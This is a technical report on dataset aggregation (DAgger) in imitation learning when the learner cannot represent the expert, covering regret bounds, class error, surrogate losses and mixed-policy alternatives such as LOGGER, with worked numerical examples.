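# Dataset aggregation when the learner cannot represent the expert

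## Learning from an expert's corrections, and what it means for the expert to be out of reach

In imitation learning, a program learns a task by copying an expert, which can be a human driver, a planning program too slow for everyday use, or a larger model. Dataset aggregation (DAgger) is one of the standard methods. The learner acts on its own, the expert names the action it would have taken in each situation the learner encountered, and the learner retrains on all the answers collected so far. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced the method in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2011) and proved that, under certain conditions, it brings the learner's performance close to the expert's.

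How close the learner can get to the expert depends on what behavior it can represent. A small network may have no setting of its weights that reproduces a strong expert's choices, in which case it will make some mistakes however many corrections it receives. Which mistakes it makes, and how serious they are, depends on the training method and the expert's labels.

### States, actions and costs

The tasks in question unfold in steps. At each step the learner is in some state s (a position on a racetrack, say), takes an action a, and moves to a new state that depends on both and perhaps on chance. A policy, written π, is a rule that picks an action in every state. An episode lasts T steps, and T is the horizon. Each action carries a cost C(s, a) between 0 and 1, and the expected total over an episode is the task cost of the policy:

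J(π) = E[C(s₁, a₁) + C(s₂, a₂) + … + C(s_T, a_T)]

Lower is better. In most imitation problems the learner never observes C, only what the expert does or would do. We hope that a policy that agrees with the expert often enough will have a J close to the expert's.

Supervised learning assumes that the examples a model sees in use come from the same source as its training examples. That assumption fails here because a policy's actions determine which states it encounters. A good driver stays near the middle of the track, so a recording of the driver's laps consists almost entirely of views from the middle. A learner that drifts towards the edge sees views unlike anything in the recording.

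### Behavioural cloning and its quadratic cost

The simplest approach ignores this. Behavioural cloning records the expert at work and trains the learner to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. Suppose the training goes well, and on states the expert visits the learner picks a different action only with probability ε. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the learner's cost can still exceed the expert's by an amount that grows with the square of the horizon:

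J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

A rough count shows where the square comes from. Until its first mistake, the learner is in states the expert might have visited, and it errs with probability about ε per step. The first mistake can happen at any of T steps, and the learner may not recover for the rest of the episode, incurring a loss of up to T. Multiplying gives T × ε × T. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) calls the extra factor of T "error compounding" and caps the bound at T, since the loss in an episode cannot exceed T.

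Take T = 100 and ε = 0.01. If mistakes had no effect on later states, the learner would make one per episode on average. The bound allows a hundred. An example due to Kääriäinen, which Ross and colleagues cite to show that quadratic growth really occurs, falls in between. In it a program predicts the next symbol of a sequence from the previous one. During training the previous symbol is always correct, but in use the program must rely on its own last output. The expected number of mistakes is

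T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2

which comes to about 29 for these values. One process that produces exactly this formula is a learner whose job is to keep repeating one of two symbols, and which slips once in a hundred times. After a slip it goes on repeating the wrong symbol until a second slip happens to put it right. With short sequences the squaring is plain to see: 10 steps give about 0.5 expected mistakes and 20 steps give about 1.9.

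*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes the same pattern in a self-driving car that learns to brake for a yellow light from recordings of a human driver. In the recordings, the previous action predicts the current one almost perfectly, because people who are braking usually keep braking. A learner that picks up this regularity scores very well on held-out recordings. On the road, it brakes once by mistake, treats its own braking as the cue to brake, and stays stopped.

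### DAgger, step by step

DAgger's answer is to collect the expert's advice in the states where the learner will need it. In its simplest form the algorithm runs like this:

1. The expert performs the task. The learner trains on the recorded pairs of state and action, exactly as in behavioural cloning, and this gives the first policy.
2. The current policy controls the system for a few episodes, and the algorithm records every state it reaches.
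3. The expert labels each of those states with the action it would have taken there. The learner's own action leaves no trace in the data.
4. The new pairs join all the pairs from earlier rounds.
5. The learner trains a new policy on the whole collection.
6. After N rounds of steps 2 to 5, the algorithm returns whichever policy did best on validation episodes.

The last step guards against a final policy that is worse than an earlier one. Textbook versions sometimes omit this step. For example, the version in Santana's *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) returns the last policy.

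Ross and colleagues also let the expert share the driving. At each step of round i, the expert's action controls the system with probability β_i, and the learner's action controls it otherwise. The original notation is β_i times one policy plus (1 − β_i) times the other, which, as Santana points out, means a random switch between the policies rather than an average of two steering angles. Mixing helps because early policies are poor and can spend whole episodes in states that a better policy would never see. The average of β_i over the rounds must tend to zero, and a common choice is to halve β_i each round.

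Two video games served as the main tests. In *Super Tux Kart*, a racing game, a human expert supplied the steering and the learner was a linear controller that read a shrunken image of the screen. Behavioural cloning did not improve as the expert drove more laps, because the laps were similar and none included a recovery from a mistake. After 15 rounds, each adding one lap of data, DAgger produced a policy that never fell off the track. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so its recordings never showed what to do right up against one. DAgger collected expert labels for that situation, and its later policies were able to get free. Mixing in some expert control after the first round helped slightly. Mario travelled an average of 3,030 units per stage when the expert's share of control halved each round,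 compared with 2,980 when the expert had control only in the first round. Stages were about 4,200 to 4,300 units long.

Labelling on demand requires a human expert to say how they would steer at each instant while the car goes wherever the learner takes it. Spencer and colleagues regard this as impractical in many settings. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* also proves that even an algorithm that can query the expert while it acts cannot avoid the quadratic growth without further assumptions. DAgger's guarantee of linear growth holds only if the expert can recover from a single wrong action with little further loss.

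### Policy class, surrogate loss and regret

The policy class, Π, is the set of all policies the learner can represent. The learner's architecture and inputs fix this set before training starts. For the linear kart controller, which reads three colour values from each of 25 × 19 pixels, Π contains every policy given by a choice of 1,425 weights and a constant. For a neural network, it contains every policy given by a setting of the weights.

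An expert is realizable if it belongs to Π and unrealizable otherwise. Li and Zhang (2022), in *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification*, use "nonrealizable" instead of "unrealizable", and other papers use "agnostic" or "misspecified". Realizability depends on both the expert and Π, so the same expert can be realizable for a large network and unrealizable for a small one.

Since the learner does not observe the task cost, training minimises a surrogate loss, which measures disagreement with the expert's labels. The simplest is the zero-one loss, which counts 1 for a wrong action and 0 for a right one. It is hard to minimise directly because a small change in the weights usually leaves every action the same and occasionally flips one, so practitioners use smooth or at least convex losses instead, such as the squared or hinge loss. This substitution is mostly harmless when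 the expert is realizable, but Li and Zhang stress that when the expert is unrealizable, it can produce a very different policy from minimising the zero-one loss.

Regret measures how well the learner does against the best it could have done with a single fixed policy. Write ℓ_i(π) for the average surrogate loss of π on the states that the policy of round i visited. Then

regret = [ℓ₁(π₁) + … + ℓ_N(π_N)] − min over π in Π of [ℓ₁(π) + … + ℓ_N(π)]

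A training procedure is "no-regret" if this quantity, divided by N, goes to zero as the number of rounds grows. DAgger retrains on all the data collected so far, which amounts to choosing, in each round, the policy that would have done best over all previous rounds. Online learning calls this strategy Follow-the-Leader. Two features of the definition of regret matter when the expert is out of reach. Regret compares the learner with the best policy in Π, and Π may not contain the expert. It also scores that best policy on states that other policies visited, though the best policy might have visited different states if it had been in control.

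The second term of the formula, divided by N, is the class error ε_N, the smallest average surrogate loss that any single policy in the class achieves on the states visited during training. If the class contains the expert and the loss is zero-one, ε_N is zero. Otherwise it can stay above zero no matter how long training lasts.

### An expert that no linear rule can copy

For example, suppose a state has two features, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. The expert goes left when the two are equal and right when they differ. The learner is linear and goes left when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b ≥ 0 and right otherwise. Training can set w₁, w₂ and b to any values.

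To copy the expert, the learner must go left in the states (0,0) and (1,1), so b ≥ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b ≥ 0. Adding these gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≥ 0. It must also go right in (1,0) and (0,1), so w₁ + b < 0 and w₂ + b < 0, and adding these gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0. The two sums contradict each other, so the learner cannot copy the expert. This is the classic exclusive-or problem with the labels swapped. *The XOR Problem*, a chapter of university lecture notes, counts sixteen possible rules on two binary features, of which a linear learner can represent all but exclusive-or and its complement.

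So the learner errs in at least one of the four states. The linear rule "go left only if both features are 1" achieves this minimum, since it is wrong only in (0,0). If all four states come up equally often, the class error under zero-one loss is 1/4. A learner that settles on this rule has zero regret from then on, because no rule in its class does better, but it still disagrees with the expert about 25 times in a hundred steps, and more labels would not reduce that.

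If one state is rare, the best linear policy errs only in that state, and the class error shrinks to the state's share of visits. But the learner's actions affect how often it visits each state. Depending on the task, a policy that takes the wrong action in (0,0) may visit (0,0) more often than before, so the mistake that added the least error on the old data may add much more when the policy runs.

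The choice of surrogate loss also matters here. If we code left as +1 and right as −1, and the four states are equally common, the squared and logistic losses are both minimised at w₁ = w₂ = b = 0. This rule has no preference in any state, although another linear rule gets three of the four right.

Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, distinguish three sources of error. Optimisation error comes from a search that misses the best policy in the class, finite-sample error from too few demonstrations, and misspecification error, the kind seen here, from a class that does not contain the expert. For a fixed class, better algorithms and more data reduce the first two but not misspecification error. Adding one hidden layer of two units, or a third input equal to x₁x₂, is enough to represent the agreement rule exactly, but either addition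 changes Π.

Realizability also affects whether DAgger is needed. With a realizable expert and unlimited demonstrations, behavioural cloning can drive ε, and therefore T²ε, to zero. Spencer and colleagues found that several benchmarks then popular in imitation research were easy in this sense, and that plain cloning did very well on them. In what they call the hard regime, the expert is unrealizable and never visits some states, so a learner that reaches one of those states has no demonstration to imitate. They argue that interaction with the expert is unavoidable in this regime, which means DAgger is most needed where the learner cannot follow all of the expert's labels.

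### Too small a class, or too little information

*Imitation Learning by Coaching* (He, Daumé and Eisner, 2012) gives two reasons why an expert can be hard to imitate. The learner's policy class may be too limited to contain a policy close to the expert's, or the expert may have information about the environment that the learner cannot infer from the state it observes. Both leave a large class error, and Espinosa-Dice and colleagues classify both as misspecification. Their examples include human drivers at a junction who understand hand gestures that the car cannot recognise, and walking robots that learn in simulation from an expert with access to quantities that no real sensor measures.

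A learner that is missing a feature needs a different repair from one whose policy class is too limited, as the two-feature task shows. Suppose the learner sees x₁ but not x₂, and all four states are equally common. Whatever x₁ is, the expert goes left half the time, so every policy that depends on x₁ alone, from a linear rule to the largest network, is wrong half the time. Only finding out x₂ would help. If the learner sees both features but is linear, the labels are consistent and a slightly larger network learns them all.

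In published experiments the two difficulties often occur together. The *Mario* expert was a planner that read the game's internal state and simulated the consequences of each button press, while the learner was a set of four linear classifiers that used features of the screen. He and colleagues tested their own method on a program that acquires measurements one at a time to classify an object. Their expert had access to the correct class, so it could immediately choose a measurement that moved the classification toward that class. They attributed the gap that remained after training to an insufficient policy class and suggested using nonlinear policies. This explanation seems at best half right, since a nonlinear policy would also lack access to the correct class.

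From here on, this report considers a learner whose policy class is too small to include any policy that acts as the expert does, even though the learner may see everything the expert sees.

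## What the no-regret guarantee still promises

Ross and colleagues did not assume that the policy class contains the expert, so their theorem also applies when the learner cannot represent the expert. It bounds how much worse the learner's policy can perform than the expert's. Part of this bound shrinks with more training, and the rest depends on how closely the best policy in the class can imitate the expert.

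### The cost of a single deviation

Suppose the learner controls the first t steps of an episode and the expert controls the rest, and write K_t for the expected cost. Then K₀ is the expert's own cost, K_T is the learner's, and the gap between them is a sum of small changes:

J(π) − J(expert) = (K₁ − K₀) + (K₂ − K₁) + … + (K_T − K_{T−1})

Each bracket compares two arrangements that differ only at step t. In both, the learner acts before that step and the expert acts after it. Both therefore arrive at step t in the same states with the same probabilities, and the learner reaches these states by its own actions. So K_t − K_{t−1} is the average extra cost of letting the learner instead of the expert choose the action at step t, with the expert in control afterwards.

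If the learner chooses as the expert would, this cost is zero. Otherwise it is at most the recovery cost u, which is by definition the most that one wrong action can add when the expert takes over afterwards. If the learner disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the states it visits, then adding up the T steps gives

J(π) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

The size of u depends on the task. If the task cost counts disagreements with the expert, u is at most 1. On a track where the expert can get back to the middle within a few steps, u is small and does not grow with T. If one wrong turn sends the car over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the bound is then no better than the T²ε of behavioural cloning. *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) extends the definition to continuous actions. There u limits the extra cost per unit of distance between the learner's action and the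 expert's, so a small error in the steering angle counts for little. This suits a limited controller, which may never match the expert's angle exactly but may stay close to it.

A small u reflects the expert's skill at recovering, which a limited learner may lack. Suppose the car starts to skid and the expert would regain control at a cost of 5. A learner that cannot represent the necessary countersteering might skid for 40 steps. The expert's recovery cost is still 5, and the bound still holds because the learner keeps disagreeing with the expert during the skid, and each disagreement raises ε.

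### Class error and regret

DAgger therefore needs a policy with a small loss on the states that it visits itself. In round i that loss is ℓ_i(π_i). Rearranging the definition of regret and dividing by the number of rounds N gives

[ℓ₁(π₁) + … + ℓ_N(π_N)] / N = ε_N + regret / N

At least one of the N policies does no worse than this average. As long as the surrogate loss is never smaller than the zero-one loss, that policy satisfies

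J(π) ≤ J(expert) + uT(ε_N + regret / N)

Ross and colleagues assume a strongly convex loss, meaning one whose curvature never falls below some positive amount. Follow-the-Leader then keeps regret / N down to about 1/N, apart from logarithmic factors. (With the zero-one loss itself, there are tasks on which no learner confined to Π can keep regret low.) A number of rounds roughly proportional to uT is enough to turn the regret term into a constant, which leaves

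J(π) ≤ J(expert) + uTε_N + O(1)

where O(1) stands for an amount that does not grow with T.

If T = 100 and u = 5, then uT = 500, and a class error of 0.02 allows 10 units of extra cost. If the summed regret grows slowly, as expected with a strongly convex loss, it might be 4 after 100 rounds and 6 after 1,000. The regret term then falls from 20 units to 3, while the class error still allows 10. With a class error of 0.2, the allowance is 100 units, which is the most an episode can cost, so the bound guarantees nothing.

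The bound is vacuous once the class error reaches 1/u, whatever the horizon. The linear learner in the exclusive-or example has a class error of 1/4 when the four states are equally common, so the bound is vacuous for any u of 4 or more.

A policy can perform well even when the bound is empty. The derivation assumes that every disagreement with the expert does the worst-case harm, u, but a learner that disagrees in one state out of five may do almost as well as the expert if the choice of action hardly matters in those states. However, DAgger's training ignores the difference between minor and serious disagreements, and on some tasks a no-regret learner settles on the worse of two available policies.

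The constant in O(1) can also be large. If the expert shares control during training, the data come from states that the learner alone might not reach, and Ross and colleagues add a term for this mismatch. When the expert's share halves each round, T = 100 and the loss is at most 1, this term adds at most about 17/N of loss per step. If uT = 500, that still allows about 9 units of cost after 1,000 rounds.

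Estimating losses from a finite number of episodes adds a larger term. By the same analysis, getting this term below one unit with 95% confidence takes about 1.5 million episodes, although Ross and colleagues expect a finer argument to reduce this considerably. Their kart stopped falling off the track after 15 laps of data, so the theorem is more useful for identifying which quantities matter than for predicting how long training will take.

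### The class error depends on the run

Nobody can compute the class error before training, because it depends on the states that N successive policies visit, and those policies do not exist yet.

ε_N is easy to estimate after training. DAgger's last update fits a policy to the data from all rounds, and if the optimiser has found the best fit, that policy's training loss estimates ε_N. A training loss that stays high as data accumulate suggests that the policy class is too small, though missing information or inconsistent labels would have the same effect.

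Two runs on the same task can end with different class errors. Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, prove this type of result with a three-step task. The policy class has two members, "always left" and "always right". The expert goes left at the start, then goes left on the left branch and right on the right branch. Going left at the start sometimes fails and puts the learner on the right branch. Suppose this happens a quarter of the time and training begins with one expert demonstration.

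- Three times in four, the demonstration reads left, left, left. DAgger then almost always settles on "always left", which disagrees with the expert in 1/6 of the states it visits.
- One time in four, the demonstration reads left, right, right, so the first policy is "always right". From then on every episode takes the right branch and yields the labels left, right, right again. "Always right" remains the best fit forever, with a class error of 1/3.

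Five demonstrations instead of one would reduce the chance of the bad start to about 1.6%. After a bad start, running more episodes under DAgger would not help, because every episode looks the same.

Li and Zhang's 2022 paper removes the dependence on the run by using the worst case, which is the largest class error that any sequence of N policies could produce. In the exclusive-or example this is 1/4, because a linear rule can place its one error in the rarest of the four states. Nobody can check every sequence of policies in a realistic task.

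Li and Zhang (2024) call the class-error term "runtime dependent" and note that controlling it usually takes extra assumptions. One such assumption is that a fixed distribution of states covers everything the learner might encounter. Suppose no policy visits any state with more than ten times its probability under this distribution, and some policy in the class disagrees with the expert on 0.5% of states drawn from it. That policy then disagrees with the expert at most 5% of the time on the states of any run, so ε_N is at most 0.05. This bound can be calculated before training starts, but with uT = 500 it still allows 25 units of extra cost.

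### One policy has to fit every round

DAgger keeps the expert's labels for the states that poor early policies visited, and these labels can be manoeuvres that never occur in normal operation. A single policy has to fit all the labels, so a limited learner may have to compromise between normal driving and rare recoveries.

Laskey and colleagues built a simulation in which this compromise ruins the result. A point-shaped robot must travel to a target. In a second region past the target, the robot is four times as heavy. The expert uses a separate linear controller in each region, but the learner can represent only one.

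Expert demonstrations stay in the first region, so behavioural cloning had only one controller to copy, and it reached the expert's performance. Under DAgger, the robot entered the second region, and the learner had to fit one linear rule to labels from two controllers. Its performance, averaged over 200 trials, did not converge to the expert's. No member of the learner's class can match the expert on all states, but one can match it on the states in the expert's own demonstrations.

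DAgger weights all examples equally, so data from five bad early rounds makes up half the dataset after ten rounds but only 5% after a hundred. This dilution helps only if later policies avoid the difficult states. A policy that is a poor compromise can lead the robot back to them, which adds more of the data that caused the compromise.

Recovery data can also help a limited learner despite the added burden. In another experiment, Laskey and colleagues generated 100 grid worlds of 15 × 15 cells, with penalty cells to avoid and moves that did not always go as intended. With a linear learner that could not represent the expert, DAgger clearly outperformed cloning, although neither matched the expert. With decision trees up to 100 levels deep, both methods reached the expert's level at the same rate, so DAgger gave no advantage. The point-mass task shows that a limited learner is not guaranteed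 to benefit from DAgger.

The same researchers had ten students teach a real robot arm to push one object away from a cluster. Policies trained on retrospective corrections succeeded about 40% of the time, compared with 60% for policies trained on demonstrations alone. The correction-trained policies also fitted held-out labels from their own data less well. Their average error in how far the arm should extend was 3.4 mm, compared with 2.1 mm for the demonstration-trained policies.

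Complex recoveries, such as backing up before trying again, may explain the worse fit. But the students' corrections were also inconsistent. When five of them tried to reproduce their own earlier controls while watching a video, the correlation for the arm's extension was only 0.22. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the worse fit came from a policy class that was too small and how much from noisy labels.

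Li and Zhang's 2022 paper also gives a bound that avoids the compromise. It compares the learner in each round with the best policy for that round's states, so no single policy has to fit the states from every round. The resulting class error is never larger than the usual one and may be much smaller. But the learner must then have low regret against a benchmark that changes every round, which is much harder than having low regret against a fixed policy.

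### The surrogate loss can favour a different policy

The ε_N in the theorem is a surrogate loss, and when the learner cannot represent the expert, it can be much larger than the rate of disagreement. In the exclusive-or example with four equally common states, the squared loss and the hinge loss are both lowest when all the weights are zero, and both then equal 1 in every state. The best linear rule disagrees with the expert a quarter of the time, but ε_N is 1, so the bound is vacuous for any u of 1 or more.

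Practitioners accept this because no-regret learning on the classification loss itself is not always tractable for infinite classes, such as all linear classifiers (Ross and Bagnell, *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, 2014).

The surrogate loss and the zero-one loss may rank policies differently, which makes a loose bound matter more. *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (Ben-David, Loker and colleagues, 2012) gives an example with a single feature x. To put numbers on it, suppose that in 90% of states x is either 0.05 or −0.05, and the expert goes right when x is positive and left when it is negative. In the other 10%, x is either 1 or −1 and the expert does the opposite. Positive and negative values are equally common in each group. The rule "right if x is positive" disagrees with the expert 10% of the time,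 but minimising the squared, logistic or hinge loss produces the reverse rule, which disagrees 90% of the time.

The reason is that a linear score is proportional to x, so a given weight has twenty times as much effect on the score in the rare states as in the common ones. Moving the weight slightly from zero towards the correct rule therefore lowers the loss in the common states by less than it raises the loss in the rare ones. Ben-David and colleagues show that, for any convex loss, making the common values of x small enough can bring the minimiser's error rate arbitrarily close to 1, even though another linear rule is almost always right.

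This cannot happen with the usual losses if a linear rule fits the labels perfectly. The theory of "calibrated" losses shows that minimising them leads to the best possible classifier, but Ben-David and colleagues stress that it applies only if the class contains that classifier, so a limited learner does not have this assurance.

A margin helps, meaning that a good rule gets most states right with a score well away from zero. If the features are scaled so that x is at most 1 in size, and some rule with weights of size at most B gives the right action with a score of size at least 1 in all but a fraction ν of states, then the policy that minimises the hinge loss disagrees with the expert in less than a fraction (B + 1)ν of states. If the common values in the example were ±0.5 instead of ±0.05, B would be 2 and the limit would be 30%.

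Ben-David and colleagues prove that no convex loss can improve on this worst-case limit by more than a factor of two. Strongly convex losses do worse, because their errors can grow with B² instead of B. This is a problem for DAgger, whose analysis relies on strong convexity to keep regret low. A common compromise is to use the hinge loss and add a penalty on the size of the weights, which makes the objective strongly convex. Ross and colleagues trained the classifiers for *Super Mario Bros.* this way.

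### Comparison with behavioural cloning

Behavioural cloning has its own class error, which is the lowest rate at which any policy in Π disagrees with the expert on the expert's states. Li and Zhang split each method's extra cost into an approximation term, which remains however much data the learner has, and an estimation term, which shrinks with more data. For cloning, the approximation term is T² times this class error. For interactive learning, it is uT times the class error on the states that the learner's policies visit. With T = 100, the two terms compare as follows.

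| Class error | Cloning (T² × class error) | Interactive, u = 5 | Interactive, u = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 20 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 5 | 50 |
| 0.02 | 200 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 2,000 | 100 | 1,000 |

Entries of 100 or more are empty bounds. Cloning reaches that point at a class error of 1/T, and interactive learning at 1/u.

Comparing the two methods within a row does not show that interaction always wins, because their class errors are measured on different states. The same learner and expert usually belong in a different row for each method. In the point-mass task, one linear controller can match the expert throughout the demonstrations, so cloning's class error and approximation term are essentially zero. DAgger's data also include the second region, so its class error is not zero, and its better multiplier does not make up for that.

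With T = 100 and u = 5, the interactive term is smaller than cloning's as long as the class error on the learner's states is less than T/u = 20 times the class error on the expert's. If the best policy disagrees with the expert in 0.2% of the expert's states, cloning's term is 20 units. The interactive term is 10 units if the class error on the learner's states is 2%, and 25 units if it is 5%.

Class error could also be lower with dataset aggregation than with cloning. A racing driver might spend much of each lap on a technical shortcut that the learner cannot handle. A learner that never takes the shortcut gets one label wrong at the entrance and collects none from inside.

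The estimation terms also differ. In Li and Zhang's analysis, the number of expert labels needed for a given accuracy grows with T⁴ for cloning and with u²T² for their interactive algorithms. With T = 100 and u = 5, the requirement for cloning is 400 times larger, ignoring factors that depend on the number of actions and the policy class. Those labels only bring the learner closer to the limit set by the class error.

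If the learner can represent the expert and the expert always picks the same action in the same state, only the estimation terms remain. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) cite a 2024 proof by Foster and colleagues that the apparent advantage of interactive imitation over cloning disappears if the learner can represent the expert accurately. Viano, Moulin and colleagues also ran experiments with an expert network 64 units wide and progressively narrower learner networks. DAgger performed worse than a method that asks the expert for the same kind of labels but uses them to learn the value of each action. The gap was widest when the learner was much smaller than the expert.

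## When low regret cannot be reached

The bound in the previous section is useful only if the learner's average regret shrinks towards zero. Li and Zhang (2022) proved that this can be impossible when actions are discrete, the loss counts disagreements, and the expert is unrealizable. On some such tasks, every learner that picks its policies from Π has regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. This holds for any rule the learner uses to pick, including a random one, and more labels do not help.

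### A task with two policies

The proof uses a task with three states: a fork, a left room and a right room. Each episode starts at the fork, where going left leads to the left room and going right to the right room. The learner then stays in that room for the remaining T − 1 steps whatever it does. In the left room, the action "left" incurs a penalty of 1 and "right" incurs none. In the right room, the penalties are reversed. Neither action is penalized at the fork.

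The expert goes left at the fork. In either room it picks the free action, so its total cost is zero. The policy class has two members, "always left" and "always right". With T = 10, they do as follows:

- "Always left" agrees with the expert at the fork and disagrees on the nine steps in the left room, so its loss is 0.9. On the same states, "always right" has a loss of only 0.1.
- "Always right" disagrees with the expert on all ten steps, so its loss is 1. On the same states, "always left" has a loss of 0.

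The learner's loss is at least 0.9 whichever policy it picks. Every label is either "left" or "right", so the losses of the two policies on any round's states add up to 1. Over many rounds, the better of the two therefore has an average loss of at most 0.5, and the learner's regret is at least 0.4 per round. For a general horizon T, the regret is at least (T − 2)/(2T) per round, which approaches one half as T grows.

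DAgger keeps switching between two policies on this task. If it starts with "always left", it collects one "left" label and nine "right" labels, so the best fit is "always right". The next round adds ten "left" labels, bringing the totals to 11 "left" and 9 "right", so the best fit is "always left" again. In the long run, DAgger plays "always left" five times for every four times it plays "always right". Its average loss is about 0.94, the class error is 0.5, and each episode has a cost of 9.

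In ordinary online classification, a learner can avoid this problem by tossing a coin to choose between the two policies. The examples for the round are fixed before the toss, so the learner's expected loss is the average of the two policies' losses, which is 0.5. In imitation learning, the examples come from whichever policy the coin selected, and each policy leads to the room where it is wrong. Li and Zhang compare this to a 1966 result by Thomas Cover, in which an adversary who sees the learner's random choices can force linear regret. The three-state task has no adversary and its rules never change, but regret is still linear because the states depend on the chosen policy.

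More informative labels do not help either, because the theorem also holds if the expert reports how much each action would add to the total cost. In a related result, *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that if the expert is outside the policy class, a learner that can ask for the expert's action values gets no better statistical guarantee than one that cannot.

Similar failures occur outside imitation learning. *Online Set Learning from Precision and Recall Feedback* (2026) studies learners that choose sets of items. It proves that when no set in the class is perfect, a learner restricted to the class can have linear regret, even if the class is very simple. The remedy is to let the learner go outside the class and output either nothing or everything whenever every set in the class does badly.

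### Why the original theorem still holds

Ross and colleagues assumed a strongly convex loss, and they acknowledged that this required more than earlier methods did, which needed only a classifier. The three-state task does not meet this assumption. Its loss counts disagreements, and its policy class contains nothing between "always left" and "always right", so a small change in the data can switch the best fit from one to the other.

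We can restore the assumption by representing the learner as a single number w between −1 and 1 and training it with the squared loss, with left coded as +1 and right as −1. The learner goes left when w ≥ 0. Follow-the-Leader sets w to the average of all labels so far. Over many rounds, w and the average regret under the squared loss both approach zero, as the original theorem requires. But w keeps changing sign, so the learner keeps switching between the two rooms and every episode still has a cost of 9.

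The two theorems do not conflict, because the convex loss removes the regret term but makes the class error too large for the bound to guarantee anything. As in the exclusive-or example, the squared loss ends up at 1 in every state, so the class error is 1.

For continuous actions, such as a steering angle, the squared loss is a natural measure of disagreement and can be strongly convex in the policy's parameters. Li and Zhang's theorem is about choices that cannot be averaged, such as which button to press. It also matters for policies such as decision trees, where convexity is hard to establish for any loss.

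### Mixing policies at every step

Li and Zhang's way out is to let the learner play mixed policies. A mixed policy has a weight for each member of Π, and at every step it draws a member at random according to the weights and takes that member's action. Write u[h] for the weight of policy h, which has nothing to do with the recovery cost u. The loss of the mixed policy on round i's states is then

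ℓ_i(mixed) = sum over h in Π of u[h] × ℓ_i(h)

This is linear in the weights, and there are many algorithms with low regret for linear losses. The best mixture in hindsight is never better than the best single policy, because a weighted average cannot be lower than its smallest term. The learner therefore still competes against the best single policy in Π. Li and Zhang call the resulting scheme LOGGER, and each round has four steps:

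1. An algorithm for linear losses chooses the weights.
2. The mixed policy controls the system, and the expert labels a sample of the states it visits.
3. The learner computes the error rate of every policy in Π on these labels.
4. The algorithm uses these error rates to choose the next weights.

Hedge, one suitable algorithm, gives each policy a weight proportional to exp(−η × the policy's total loss so far), where η sets how fast the weights change. With B policies in the class, its regret over N rounds grows like √(N ln B), so its average regret per round approaches zero as N grows.

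In the three-state task with T = 10, suppose the mixed policy goes left with probability p. It enters the left room with probability p, and once there it picks the costly action with probability p at each step. The right room works the same way with 1 − p, so the expected cost is

9 × [p² + (1 − p)²]

At p = 5/9, "always left", "always right" and the mixed policy all have a loss of 0.5 on the states that the mixed policy visits, so regret is zero. DAgger alternates between the two policies in the same proportions, but it switches between rounds, while the mixed policy switches within an episode. The mixed policy's cost is about 4.6, roughly half of DAgger's, and comes from the class error, which no choice of weights can remove.

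The learner must draw a policy at every step. If it draws one at the start of an episode and keeps it, it always ends up in the room where that policy is wrong, and the cost is 9 for any p. Sun and colleagues (2017) used this per-episode version in an earlier analysis. Li and Zhang point out that its loss no longer measures the true cost. With p = 1/2, the loss corresponds to a cost of 4.5, because it is computed as if the action in a room were independent of how the learner got there. The two are perfectly correlated when one policy controls the whole episode.

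When a mixture switches policies at random, a switch to a bad one can ruin an episode. Ross and colleagues designed DAgger partly to avoid this problem. They compared it with SMILe, an older method that also draws a policy at every step. After 20 rounds in *Super Tux Kart*, SMILe's kart still fell off the track about twice per lap. SMILe's weighting may explain part of this, since it favours the earliest policies. With the settings used, the first policy was chosen about 11% of the time and the twentieth about 1.5%. LOGGER sets its weights by performance, so it chooses a policy less often as evidence accumulates that the policy performs badly.

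The learner also avoids the trap if it fixes its policy for the early steps before training the later ones. Forward training, from Ross and Bagnell's 2010 paper, trains a separate policy for each step in order, so the states at step t are fixed before the learner chooses the policy for step t. In the three-state task, it would learn to go left at the fork and right at every later step, with zero cost. However, it has to train T policies one after another and cannot stop early, which Ross and colleagues considered impractical for long tasks. Viano and colleagues use the same order in their value-based method because otherwise the policy they are improving would also determine the states on which they measure its error.

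### The cost of computing the weights

Hedge needs a separate weight for every policy. If each of the linear kart controller's 1,425 parameters could take only two values, the class would have 2^1425 policies. The regret bound would still be tolerable, since ln B is only about 990, but no computer could store that many weights.

Li and Zhang's first practical algorithm, LOGGER-M, works without writing out the list. It adds randomly labelled examples to the data, trains a classifier, repeats this many times with fresh random labels, and gives every resulting policy equal weight. A second version, LOGGER-ME, first runs a provisional mixture to estimate the losses of the next one. This works because a small change in the weights changes the visited states only slightly. The extra run reduces the number of rounds from about u²T²/ε² to about uT²/ε for an estimation error of ε. With u = 5, T =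 100 and ε = 1, and ignoring other factors, the number falls from 250,000 to 50,000. The number of expert labels is roughly the same.

Both algorithms need a small set of states on which any two policies in the class disagree at least once. Researchers know of such sets for only a few kinds of policy class.

### Dynamic regret is hard to compute

Dynamic regret is regret against the per-round benchmark from the previous section, the best policy for each round's states. Mixed policies make low ordinary regret possible, but Li and Zhang show that probably no efficient general algorithm can achieve low dynamic regret.

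When dynamic regret is low in a round, no member of Π would do much better than the mixed policy on the states that the mixed policy visits. In the three-state task, the weights 5/9 and 4/9 have this property. Such weights always exist, but finding them resembles finding a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in a two-player game where neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Li and Zhang show how to turn any two-player game into a tree-shaped imitation task. The costs at some of its end states encode the players' payoffs, and any weights with low dynamic regret give an approximate equilibrium of the game.

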